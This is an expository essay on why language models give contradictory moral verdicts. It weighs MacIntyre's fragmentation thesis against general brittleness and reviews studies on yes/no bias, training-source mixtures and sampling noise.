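# Telling inherited moral incoherence from general brittleness in language models

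## Two explanations for contradictory moral verdicts

Large language models sometimes give contradictory answers to the same moral question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a set of established moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing someone for the greater good. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, while others told the same story word for word but asked whether the model opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without step-by-step reasoning, mostly answered "no" to both, which implies that the act is wrong by the first answer but permissible by the second. On Huang's scale, −1 means that a model answers "no" to both questions every time, and 0 means that on average the switch of question makes no difference. Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, the largest effect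 in the study, though Huang could not decode all of its replies and the figure rests on fewer trials than planned.

One explanation for these contradictory verdicts is that the model learned from writers who belong to rival moral traditions and picked up their conflict along with their vocabulary. Another is that models are generally unreliable, so trivial changes to a question can change the answer on any subject, including morality. Both are plausible, and they predict the same thing for a single pair of answers like the one above.

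### What counts as a contradiction

A verdict is the answer a model gives to a question that asks for a judgment, such as "permissible" or "wrong". Two verdicts contradict each other when they pass opposite judgments on the same act in the same circumstances. A model is often right to change its verdict when the circumstances change. Suppose a model says that a doctor may switch off a patient's ventilator and then, on learning that the patient had begged to be kept alive, says that the doctor may not. The patient's plea matters morally, so a model that ignored it would be worse, even if its verdicts looked consistent.

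Moral traditions disagree about which facts matter. Many utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, see no intrinsic moral difference between killing a patient and letting the patient die if the outcome is the same, but many Catholic moralists see a very large one. If a model condemns the killing but permits letting the patient die, these utilitarians would call it inconsistent, while these Catholic moralists would say it had recognized a real distinction. An experimenter who scores the two verdicts as a contradiction has therefore sided with the utilitarians.

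Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the facts of the case fixed and changing only how they ask about it. Huang never altered the stories. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged which of two situations was morally worse. Each pair appeared in both orders, since swapping the order adds no information about either situation. Equivalent forms are versions of a question that differ in wording, order or answer format but call for the same answer.

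People can disagree even about whether two questions are equivalent. Someone with no view about an act might honestly say "no" both when asked if they approve of it and when asked if they oppose it, so the two answers contradict each other only if the questions are meant as opposites. Huang acknowledges this assumption, but also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales. Every model's ratings ranged from strongly against to strongly in favor, depending on the dilemma, so neutrality about every dilemma is a poor explanation for a model that says "no" nearly every time.

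### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of writing, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this by minimizing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability.

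That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose seven writers in ten complete a sentence about an act with "wrong" and three in ten with "permissible", and nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of writer this is. The best prediction is then 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "permissible". At this stage of training, a confident "wrong" would raise the average, because the penalty for near-certainty is heavy in the three cases in ten where the prediction fails.

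A model with only this training is a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Post-training can raise the probability of a verdict from 0.7 to 0.99, or make the opposite verdict more likely. The output is still a set of probabilities, and the software around the model usually draws each word at random according to them, so the same prompt can produce "wrong" on one run and "permissible" on the next.

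### MacIntyre's fragmentation thesis

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed that people might inherit a broken moral vocabulary. First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* compares the book's opening thought experiment to Walter Miller's science-fiction novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*. In MacIntyre's scenario, the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and kill physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from torn pages, half-chapters and instruments that nobody knows how to use. Children memorize bits of the periodic table, and adults debate relativity and phlogiston, a long-abandoned theory of burning, as if they were still rival theories. People use words like "mass" in fairly regular ways, but they have lost the beliefs that gave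 the words their meaning, and hardly anyone notices.

MacIntyre suggests that moral language is now in this condition. His claim, called the fragmentation thesis here, is that modern moral language consists of remnants of traditions that once gave it sense. According to Church Life Journal's summary of the book, he thinks moral rules used to belong to a picture of human beings as having a purpose, and following the rules was how people got from what they happened to be to what they could become. In his account, Enlightenment philosophers gave up the purpose, kept many of the rules, and looked for another basis for them. MacIntyre (1984), in *The Claims of After Virtue*, argues that modern moral debates are so peculiarly hard to settle because these philosophers failed. He also holds that only the Aristotelian tradition of the virtues offers a rationally defensible alternative, but one can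 accept his account of the problem without accepting his solution.

His evidence comes in the second chapter, in the form of arguments that anyone might hear on the radio. One pair concerns private schools and private medicine:

- Justice requires that all citizens have, as far as possible, an equal chance to develop their talents. That takes equal access to health care and education. So the state should provide both out of taxation, nobody should be able to buy an unfair share, and private schools and private medical practice should be abolished.
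- People have a right to take on only those obligations that they choose. So doctors must be free to practice on their own terms and patients to choose their doctors, and likewise for teachers and parents. Private schools and private practice should therefore exist, and the state should also stop restricting practice through licensing.

Each conclusion follows from its premises, but one argument starts from equality and the other from liberty. MacIntyre says that our society has no established way of weighing the two, which makes the premises incommensurable. Once the two sides have argued back to their premises, they can only repeat themselves. MacIntyre also traces the premises to different thinkers, those of the first argument to Rousseau and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, and those of the second to Adam Smith.

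Meléndez points out in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement* that MacIntyre's target is moral disagreement that cannot be resolved, rather than severe disagreement in general, which ancient Athens also had on MacIntyre's own account. Conflicting moral opinions, whether from people or from machines, are therefore weak evidence for his thesis unless one also shows that argument cannot resolve them.

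MacIntyre thinks the problem also exists within individuals. He argues that if I have no reason that could persuade my opponent, I presumably had no such reason when I made up my own mind, so my position rests on something arbitrary. This is the part of his thesis that applies most naturally to a language model, which is a single system trained on the writing of every party to the dispute.

### Is moral language really in pieces?

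Jeffrey Stout, a philosopher of religion, made one of the most serious replies to MacIntyre in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). Rowland Jones's *Doing God in Public* (2011) quotes Stout's charge that MacIntyre underestimates how much people agree about the good and overestimates how much agreement they need to reason together. Quirk's *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism* reconstructs the argument, which draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson. To translate what other people say, we have to assume that most of their beliefs agree with ours, or we would have no grounds for trusting the translation. Two parties who understand each other well enough to disagree must therefore already share many beliefs. Stout finds this common ground in platitudes such as "Slavery is wrong" and in the shared language of human rights. People who argue heatedly about abortion or war still agree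 on many things that are too dull to mention.

Quirk accepts much of what Stout takes from Davidson but still defends MacIntyre. He says the platitudes are too abstract to decide cases. Two people may both hold that one may not do evil to promote good, yet disagree about a terrorist attack on an unjust regime because one of them denies that killing the regime's passive supporters is evil. To settle the disagreement, they would need either what Quirk calls middle-level agreement, on principles about as specific as the claim that military strategies that "rest upon systematically harming noncombatants" are unjust, or a shared trained judgment about how general rules apply. He thinks that liberal societies, which try to stay neutral about what a good life is, tend to weaken both.

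Quirk concedes that his disagreement with Stout is largely empirical and that his own evidence is anecdotal. That seems a fair description of the dispute, since neither philosopher measured how much people agree. Their exchange still helps narrow the search for inherited conflict in language models. If the training text contains Stout's background of agreement, models should be consistent on the platitudes, and any inherited conflict should appear when general principles are applied to particular cases.

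### The fragmentation hypothesis

Applied to language models, MacIntyre's thesis becomes the fragmentation hypothesis, the claim that models give contradictory moral verdicts because their training text contains remnants of rival traditions. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Modern moral writing contains remnants of several traditions whose premises have no common measure.
2. A base model trained on this writing learns the patterns of each tradition, and text prediction does not require it to reconcile them.
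3. Post-training leaves much of the conflict in place.
4. A model's verdict therefore depends partly on which tradition's patterns a prompt happens to call up.
5. This is why models give contradictory moral verdicts.

Stout would dispute the first premise. The second has some support. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that models' internal arrangement of moral concepts reflects the statistics of their training text, and that models represent moral tension without resolving it in advance. The third is much less secure. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023), a philosophical paper, agrees that base models retain the history and diversity of their sources, but argues that alignment removes the moral systems already in a model and leaves the values of whoever aligned it. If so, an aligned assistant might have little conflict left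 to express.

The last step, from "the text is fragmented" to "this is why verdicts conflict", needs the most evidence. Everything before it could be true and the conclusion still false. A student who has read Kant and Mill closely can argue either side of a case and still give the same verdict every time. Similarly, a model could contain both traditions but contradict itself for another reason.

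### Brittleness, and why counting contradictions is not enough

The other explanation is brittleness, a model's tendency, on any subject, to change its answer when nothing relevant to the question has changed. A model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt, so they can shift with the order of the options, their labels or the punctuation, none of which has anything to do with ethics. Huang cites several studies in which such changes altered models' answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that human moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions.

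Brittleness explains Sonnet 4.5's result very well. Huang split the score of −0.91 into −0.70 for a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 for a bias toward the option printed last. In a further test with the neutral letters A and B as answers, the model showed no clear tendency to reject the proposed act itself. It would be a stretch to attribute a bias toward the word "no" to remnants of Aristotelian ethics.

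Moral cases alone, however many, cannot show whether a model is inconsistent about morality in particular or inconsistent in general. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 30 of 100 moral questions. If it also contradicts itself on 30 of 100 comparable questions about facts or works of art, its moral contradictions need no special explanation. If it contradicts itself on only 5 of the comparable questions, its moral inconsistency is 25 percentage points higher. This difference is the moral excess.

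The questions must be comparable because writers also contradict each other about subjects such as diets and the causes of wars. Inheritance, the passing of a conflict between sources into a model's answers, can happen on any subject, and the fragmentation hypothesis concerns the moral case. Finding more contradictions on moral questions than on comparable ones would not by itself prove the hypothesis. Value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values that sometimes collide, would also lead us to expect trouble on moral questions, even if no traditions had been lost.

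Both explanations can apply to the same contradiction. Huang found that a model gave matching verdicts on paired wordings of a dilemma when it clearly favored one answer, but conflicting verdicts when it favored both almost equally. Conflicting sources might bring a model close to a tie on a moral question, and the order of the options might then determine its answer. In that case, removing either the conflict between sources or the effect of option order could eliminate the contradiction.

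## How conflicting sources in training text can produce contradictory verdicts

Inherited incoherence begins with documents that disagree, and the web has plenty of these, on facts as well as values. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the subject, cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google brought up conflicting evidence. It also describes collections of claims that divide people in online debates, such as that animals should have lawful rights.

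A model trained on such text predicts it more accurately if it uses cues about the kind of document. For example, a sentence about euthanasia is more likely to end in "wrong" if the article opened with natural law and the sanctity of life. A model that ignores the opening and predicts from overall frequencies will have a higher loss on that article, and on most others. Training therefore pushes the model to pick up signs of who is writing, even though nobody has labeled the documents by tradition.

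The wording of a user's question then makes some kinds of writer more likely than others, and the verdict shifts accordingly.

### The mixture formula

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the mathematics of this process for a different purpose, to explain how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They assumed that each training document comes from a hidden "concept", which determines what kind of text follows. A model that fits such text perfectly has to average over the concepts, giving each one a weight equal to its probability in light of the prompt. With sources in place of concepts, the formula is:

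p(v | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · p(v | k, x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *v* is a verdict and *k* is a source. The first factor, p(k | x), is the weight of a source given the prompt, and the second is the probability that a writer from that source would give the verdict. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to the source's share of the training text times how likely its writers are to use the words in the prompt.

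Suppose writers from one source would call a certain act permissible with probability 0.95, and writers from another with probability 0.05. If both sources are equally common and the prompt hints at neither, the probability of "permissible" is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. A source cue is wording that is typical of one community or tradition but adds no fact relevant to the verdict. If such a cue shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 in favor of the first source, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. An equally strong cue for the second source lowers it to 0.14. A model that always gives its more probable answer would then permit the act in one conversation and condemn it in another.

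The cue needn't be very strong. A phrase that is nine times as common in one source's writing as in the other's will move the weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1. Phrases like "expected utility" and "intrinsically evil" may well differ that much between sources.

Real models only approximate this. Xie and colleagues assumed a simple statistical process for generating documents and a model that fits it exactly. When they trained small networks on text with this structure, the networks learned from examples in the prompt, but their accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. A network can therefore show effects that look like brittleness even when hidden sources fully account for its training text.

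### What inheritance predicts

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the two sources permit the act. If a cue raises the weight of the first source by some amount, the formula implies that the probability of "permissible" rises by that amount times (*a* − *b*). In the example, switching between opposite cues raises the weight by 0.8, so the probability rises by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, from 0.14 to 0.86. If the sources had permitted the act with probabilities 0.95 and 0.85, the same switch would have raised the probability only from 0.86 to 0.94. If they agreed completely, the cues would have no effect. Inheritance therefore predicts more contradictions on questions where the sources conflict more, and very few on Stout's platitudes.

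This explanation also predicts the direction of each change. Libertarian wording should make a model more willing to permit the sale of drugs and to condemn conscription. A general bias toward the word "no" can't explain both shifts, since one is toward permission and the other toward condemnation.

Finally, if the cue stays fixed, the verdicts should be consistent with one another. A model answering like a libertarian should be about as consistent across questions as a libertarian writer, and rewording a question without changing the cue should have little effect on the verdict.

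Rewording a question without changing the cue is hard in practice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a colloquial first-person account and a formal third-person description can contain the same moral facts but occupy very different regions of the training distribution. An experimenter who considers a paraphrase neutral may have switched sources by accident, so a changed verdict is not necessarily evidence of brittleness.

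There is also some evidence against the prediction that verdicts follow cues. The language of a question should be a strong cue to which community it comes from, but *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared moral judgments across languages and found that models did not simply reproduce the values of each language's speakers. The links between the models' judgments and those values were sparse and varied by language. This weakens the case for a simple version of inheritance, although speakers of one language belong to many moral traditions, so language may be a poor guide to which sources shape a verdict.

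### Networks trained on known authors

Nobody knows exactly which sources a commercial model learned from, or how they overlap. Small artificial experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter writes the sources. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and doesn't state the author's type.

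Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. 31% of the articles the network then produced were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five propositions. When Andreas set the initial internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Two of the network's articles could contradict each other completely, though most were internally consistent.

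Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, gave each of four arithmetic operators a "true" and a "false" reading. A made-up operator might mean addition on its true reading and subtraction on its false one, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. Every equation began with a label for its writer. In one version of the training text, two writers usually used the true reading of all four operators and a third usually used the false one. Other writers appeared with only three of the operators. The network extended these writers' habits to the fourth, predicting the true reading for those who had favored true readings and the false reading for those who had favored false ones.

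In another version, each of the first three writers had their own mix of true and false readings. The network was still trained on both readings of every operator, but its predictions about the fourth were now erratic, and it predicted the false reading for the most truthful new writer.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the internal state of a network trained on the orderly version. Just before the network answered, simple classifiers could recover both the true answer and the false one from that state, whichever kind of writer the equation belonged to, and far more accurately than they could recover the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to match the writer. If large models do the same with moral questions, they may have both verdicts available at once, and a cue would only need to affect which one they output. However,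 this network had only four layers, and the writer's label was a much clearer cue than anything in ordinary prose.

These experiments show that the fragmentation hypothesis is ambiguous. If the training text comes from intact rival traditions, it resembles text by A-type and B-type authors, and a model should become consistent once a cue identifies the tradition. But MacIntyre thinks individuals are conflicted too, which would make many modern writers O-type authors, each with a different mix of remnants. A model trained on their text could contradict itself within a single conversation, and no cue would prevent it. If a source cue does make a model consistent, that would support inheritance from rival traditions but count somewhat against MacIntyre's view that the writers themselves are conflicted.

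### Which conflicts survive training

The mixture formula weights each source by its frequency. Actual training might not, and it could conceivably favor correct answers. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using math problems that appeared in the training text with both right and wrong solutions.

The main experiments used 5,000 arithmetic and algebra problems, each worked step by step, once correctly and once with an error. In one version of the text, the errors were random. A derivation that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem would go wrong in an unrelated way. In the other version, the errors were coherent because a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, applied to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov trained models of several sizes from scratch on each version.

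The usual way to test such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Imagine a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text and cannot predict which of ten possible errors to expect. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though right and wrong solutions have equal probability overall. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the generating program could have produced:

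share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors take. This is the null, the score to expect if training favors neither side. The results below are averages over four training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Pairwise wins, random errors |
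|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

Only the largest of these models favored correct solutions over random errors, and by much less than the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models' low shares do not show that they favored mistakes, because small models also gave some probability to solutions that never occurred in the text. The smallest model scored only 64.1% out of a possible 100% on a related set of problems with no errors. In a second type of corpus, each problem appeared with either a right solution or a wrong one. There, models with 12 million parameters or more showed a preference for correct solutions over random errors, which reached 59.4% at 86 million.

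No model in the table favored the correct solutions over the false rule. The coherent scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. But frequency mattered a great deal. The smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

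The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. It did worse than the correct rule at every model size, and at 86 million parameters the correct share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so the results don't support the conclusion that every consistent error survives.

### Predictability and the withdrawn explanation

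Another experiment tested what allows an error to persist. Each error came from adding a wrong amount to a product, and a "selector" determined which wrong amount appeared in which problem. The choice was random in one condition, while in the other it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. Krestnikov scored both conditions against the same set of possible errors, about 17.5 per problem.

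In models with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the selector was random and 43.4% when it was learnable. With a third selector, which followed a fixed rule too complicated for the models to learn, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with the random selector. The contrast between random and learnable selectors persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters. A rule behind the errors apparently made no difference unless the model could use it to predict them.

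It is less clear that the models had adopted the false system. They still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular error that the learnable selector picked, at 65.1% of the combined probability of the two. The models in that condition may also have been less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved results cannot distinguish this from a real shift toward the errors.

The paper's title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov has largely withdrawn. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and it may favor truth because a few true rules take less space to store than a long list of unrelated mistakes. If so, the preference for truth should grow as false systems become more complicated, and the first version of the paper reported that it did. In one experiment, going from one false rule to a random choice between two raised the pairwise score from 47% to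 79%. But the correct share barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had divided the same amount of probability between two errors, so each one was less likely to outscore the correct answer.

A second experiment failed in a similar way. When Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64, the 86-million-parameter model's preference for the correct solution over the actual error rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. But the preference fell to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the rule could have produced. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments and a possible interpretation, and no longer claims to have measured it.

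### From false algebra to moral traditions

These results suggest why organized disagreement might outlast scattered mistakes. Scattered errors split their half of the probability, so the correct solution remains much more probable than any one of them, whereas a single repeated error ties with it. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models produce their most probable solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8% of problems right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a false rule.

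The argument needs adjusting for moral verdicts, which often have only two values. A hundred people might condemn an act for a hundred eccentric reasons, but they all write "wrong", so their answers don't scatter across many values as random algebra errors do. Writers whose verdicts follow no pattern would move the probability of each verdict toward 0.5 on every question, which weakens the majority verdict without reversing it. A moral tradition shifts the probability toward permission on some questions and condemnation on others, and its vocabulary helps the model predict which. If models retain moral traditions after training, this predictability is a likely reason.

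The false rules in the table persisted, so the result does not depend on the two sides being equally true. In this respect, arithmetic is a better stand-in for morality than it first appears, even though algebra has right answers and ethics may not.

Other differences are more serious. The false rule for expanding brackets gives one answer to each problem, while a moral tradition usually doesn't. As Quirk argued against Stout, people who share a principle still need judgment to apply it. Kantians disagree about lying and utilitarians disagree about animals, so a tradition is less predictable than a rule and might compete somewhat less well in training, as random errors did. Remnants of a tradition might be even less predictable if they have lost the beliefs that once connected them. Krestnikov's solutions also had the same format whether they were right or wrong, so the experiments show that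 a rival system can survive but not that a source cue can make a model use it. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and says that competing systems of real-world knowledge remain to be tested.

### Conflicting facts in larger models

Other researchers have trained larger models on conflicting facts after their ordinary training. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model to write passages supporting false alternatives. They then continued training three models on mixtures of original and conflicting passages in ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3, keeping the total amount of text the same, and measured how often the models still gave the original answers.

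At a 2:1 ratio, with a third of the text in conflict, original answers fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B, and fell further as the share of conflicting text grew. The models recovered their original performance when the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, so the conflict had damaged what they answered from memory but not their ability to use evidence in the prompt. None of these questions was moral, which confirms that inheritance can happen on any subject. But Su and colleagues measured how often the original answer was lost, and a model that switches completely to the false fact loses that answer without contradicting itself.

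Models also give some sources more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. One style might give a person's birthplace as Nanjing and another as Paris. After training on both, a Llama model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of test statements, and it favored newspapers over social media in 60.7%. It also favored text with good spelling over text with bad spelling. Within one family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

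Li and colleagues think that models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of the text. To test this, they invented newspaper names and varied how often each name's claims agreed with other biographies. The model favored the group of names that agreed with the majority, even about people for whom there was no majority. It had almost no preference when both groups had equal support. A moral tradition whose writers are formal and usually agree with other text might therefore influence a model more than its share of the documents would suggest.

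One result from Li and colleagues conflicts with the simplest version of the cue prediction, that a cue matching a less favored source will bring back that source's answers. When they wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper facts over the novel facts in 64.8% of cases. Style alone may be too weak a cue, or the default weights may be hard to shift.

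An explicit label has a clearer effect, at least when the conflict is in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about invented entities, such as people and buildings, then added a source to each. Most models favored governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. The models did not inherit this conflict from training text, since both tables were in the prompt, but the result shows that models can use a label to choose between conflicting claims.

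Real training text also has leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the documents in several large datasets leaned the same way on each of eight policy issues and differed mainly in how far they leaned. On many moral questions, one source probably starts with much more weight than the others, unlike in the simplified example with equal weights. It would then take a stronger cue to change the verdict.

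### Looking for the conflict inside a model

If a model has learned two incompatible answers, researchers should be able to find both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, a second biography changed one fact, such as the person's university. For comparison, they also trained versions of the models without the conflicting biographies.

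A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any one of them. In GPT-2 XL, certainty rose at the same pace in the versions with and without conflict until about layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept rising in the version without conflict but fell in the other as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

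Pham and colleagues then adjusted attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When they amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer a model had not given, the model switched to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With conflicts about real people and events, the same method worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers found no evidence of a common group of heads that resolves conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the prompt determines which circuit's signal is stronger.

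This is roughly what one would expect if models implement something like the mixture formula, but it supports inherited moral conflict only indirectly. The researchers inserted the conflicts late, by training further on a single changed fact, and the weaker results on real subjects suggest that conflicts acquired in the ordinary way are more tangled. A moral tradition is presumably spread over far more of the model than a fact such as which university someone attended.

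### Does incoherent text make an incoherent model?

One might think this evidence is unnecessary because a model trained on contradictory text is bound to be incoherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) discusses an argument of this kind in asking whether coherence norms, such as the rule against believing both a claim and its negation, apply to language models. On this argument, a language model's job is to learn its training data, which is incoherent, so a model that learns it properly should have incoherent beliefs, and it seems unreasonable to demand anything else. People differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts.

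Andreas's encyclopedia is a counterexample to the simple version of this argument because it is contradictory as a whole but mostly consistent within each article. A model that learns contradictory text properly also learns that a single author seldom asserts a claim and its negation on the same page. The argument therefore explains contradictions between separate conversations, but contradictions within one conversation need another cause, such as O-type authors or brittleness.

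Conflict in the text can also lead to uncertainty, which is coherent. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. In the two-source example with equal weights, the model would believe to degree 0.50 that the act is permissible. If it also believes to degree 0.50 that the act is not permissible, the two degrees add up to 1, as probability theory requires. The model becomes incoherent when one cue raises its belief that the act is permissible to 0.86 and another lowers it to 0.14, although neither cue adds a relevant fact.

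Andreas would say that even this isn't a change of mind, because a model trained on incompatible authors has no beliefs as a whole, only those of whichever author it is imitating. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also considers whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, a particular conversation or a persona, and finds that they can change as a model deliberates. This may be the right way to describe a model's psychology, but it doesn't much help someone who asks the same moral question in two ways and gets opposite answers. The same study found that framing effects and apparently incompatible answers were much less common in the most capable models. Those models also learned from text full of disagreement, so conflict in the text alone does not determine how much a model contradicts itself.

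Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument for models that have only learned to predict text, but hold that training a model to be truthful can make it subject to coherence norms, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. This is most convincing for factual questions, where the people who rate a model's answers can check them against the same facts. On moral questions, raters from rival traditions might reward opposite verdicts as true. Hofweber and colleagues mention the more general worry that human feedback may connect a model to what the raters believe rather than to what is true.

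## How sampling, wording and answer format produce contradictory verdicts

Random sampling alone produces some contradictions. Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.7 and "permissible" with probability 0.3. If someone asks the same question in two separate conversations, the verdicts will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.99, they will differ only about 2% of the time. The rate at which verdicts differ between exact repeats of a prompt is the noise floor, and a change of wording matters only if it makes them differ more often than that.

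The noise floor, or how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt, varies a lot between models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Each model judged each dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the dilemmas, but DeepSeek V3 did so on only 86.6%. Newer models differ just as much. When Huang sent some prompts again days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its answer 98.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did so 85.6% of the time.

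When Huang asked models to rate the same acts in several equivalent forms, random variation between repeats typically accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the results, and differences between the forms accounted for the rest.

Turning off random sampling doesn't make verdicts more consistent. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something. When they reran seven of their 16 models, always choosing the most probable word, inconsistency rose. They trust the direction of this result more than its size, because it comes from an older version of their analysis. The direction makes sense. Suppose a model permits an act with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. Random sampling gives the two wordings opposite verdicts 52% of the time, while always choosing the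 more probable answer does so every time.

### Measuring a stance without yes or no

Huang's study is the most thorough attempt to separate the remaining causes. It covers 20 moral dilemmas and ten models, most of them with several reasoning settings, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Most of the dilemmas come from an earlier study in which Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward answering "no". Each dilemma offers a choice between harming somebody or breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and keeping to the rule. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results rest on the other 18. The number of trials makes the results for these dilemmas precise, but 18 is a small sample of moral questions.

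To tell whether an answer format distorts a model's verdict, one needs an estimate of what the verdict would be without it. Huang therefore estimated each model's stance, its underlying leaning on a question, from numerical ratings. The model rated how acceptable the rule-breaking course was, and separately how acceptable the alternative was. Huang varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of it meant "acceptable", and whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. This gave 24 forms, each in a new conversation, so the model could not make its ratings match by looking back at earlier ones. After converting all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Huang defined the stance as:

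θ = average rating of the rule-breaking course − average rating of the alternative

A stance of +1 means the model fully accepts breaking the rule and fully rejects the alternative, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means it favors neither. The ratings were also biased, but only modestly. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, while the largest bias in the yes/no answers was about 0.9.

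Most models ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored +0.99 on a dilemma labeled "Rwanda" when every other model's stance was negative. It took the same side on every scale and in its own words, for reasons that Huang describes as consistent with utilitarianism. Gemini 3 Flash therefore disagreed with the other models but did not contradict itself. A model might produce similar results if one tradition dominated its verdicts.

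### Answer word and printed position

A model that answers "yes" to an ordinary yes/no question affirms what the question asks, produces the word "yes", and usually picks the option that the prompt lists first. A bias toward any of the three looks the same in a single answer.

Huang's basic measure compares two questions about the same act. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors the rule-breaking course when "yes" is the answer that favors it, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the probability when "no" favors it, as in "Do you oppose?". The bias is then:

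b = p₊ − p₋

This is the scale described earlier, on which always answering "no" gives −1 and consistency gives 0. The sum of the two probabilities is also useful, because z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 cancels the bias and leaves the stance.

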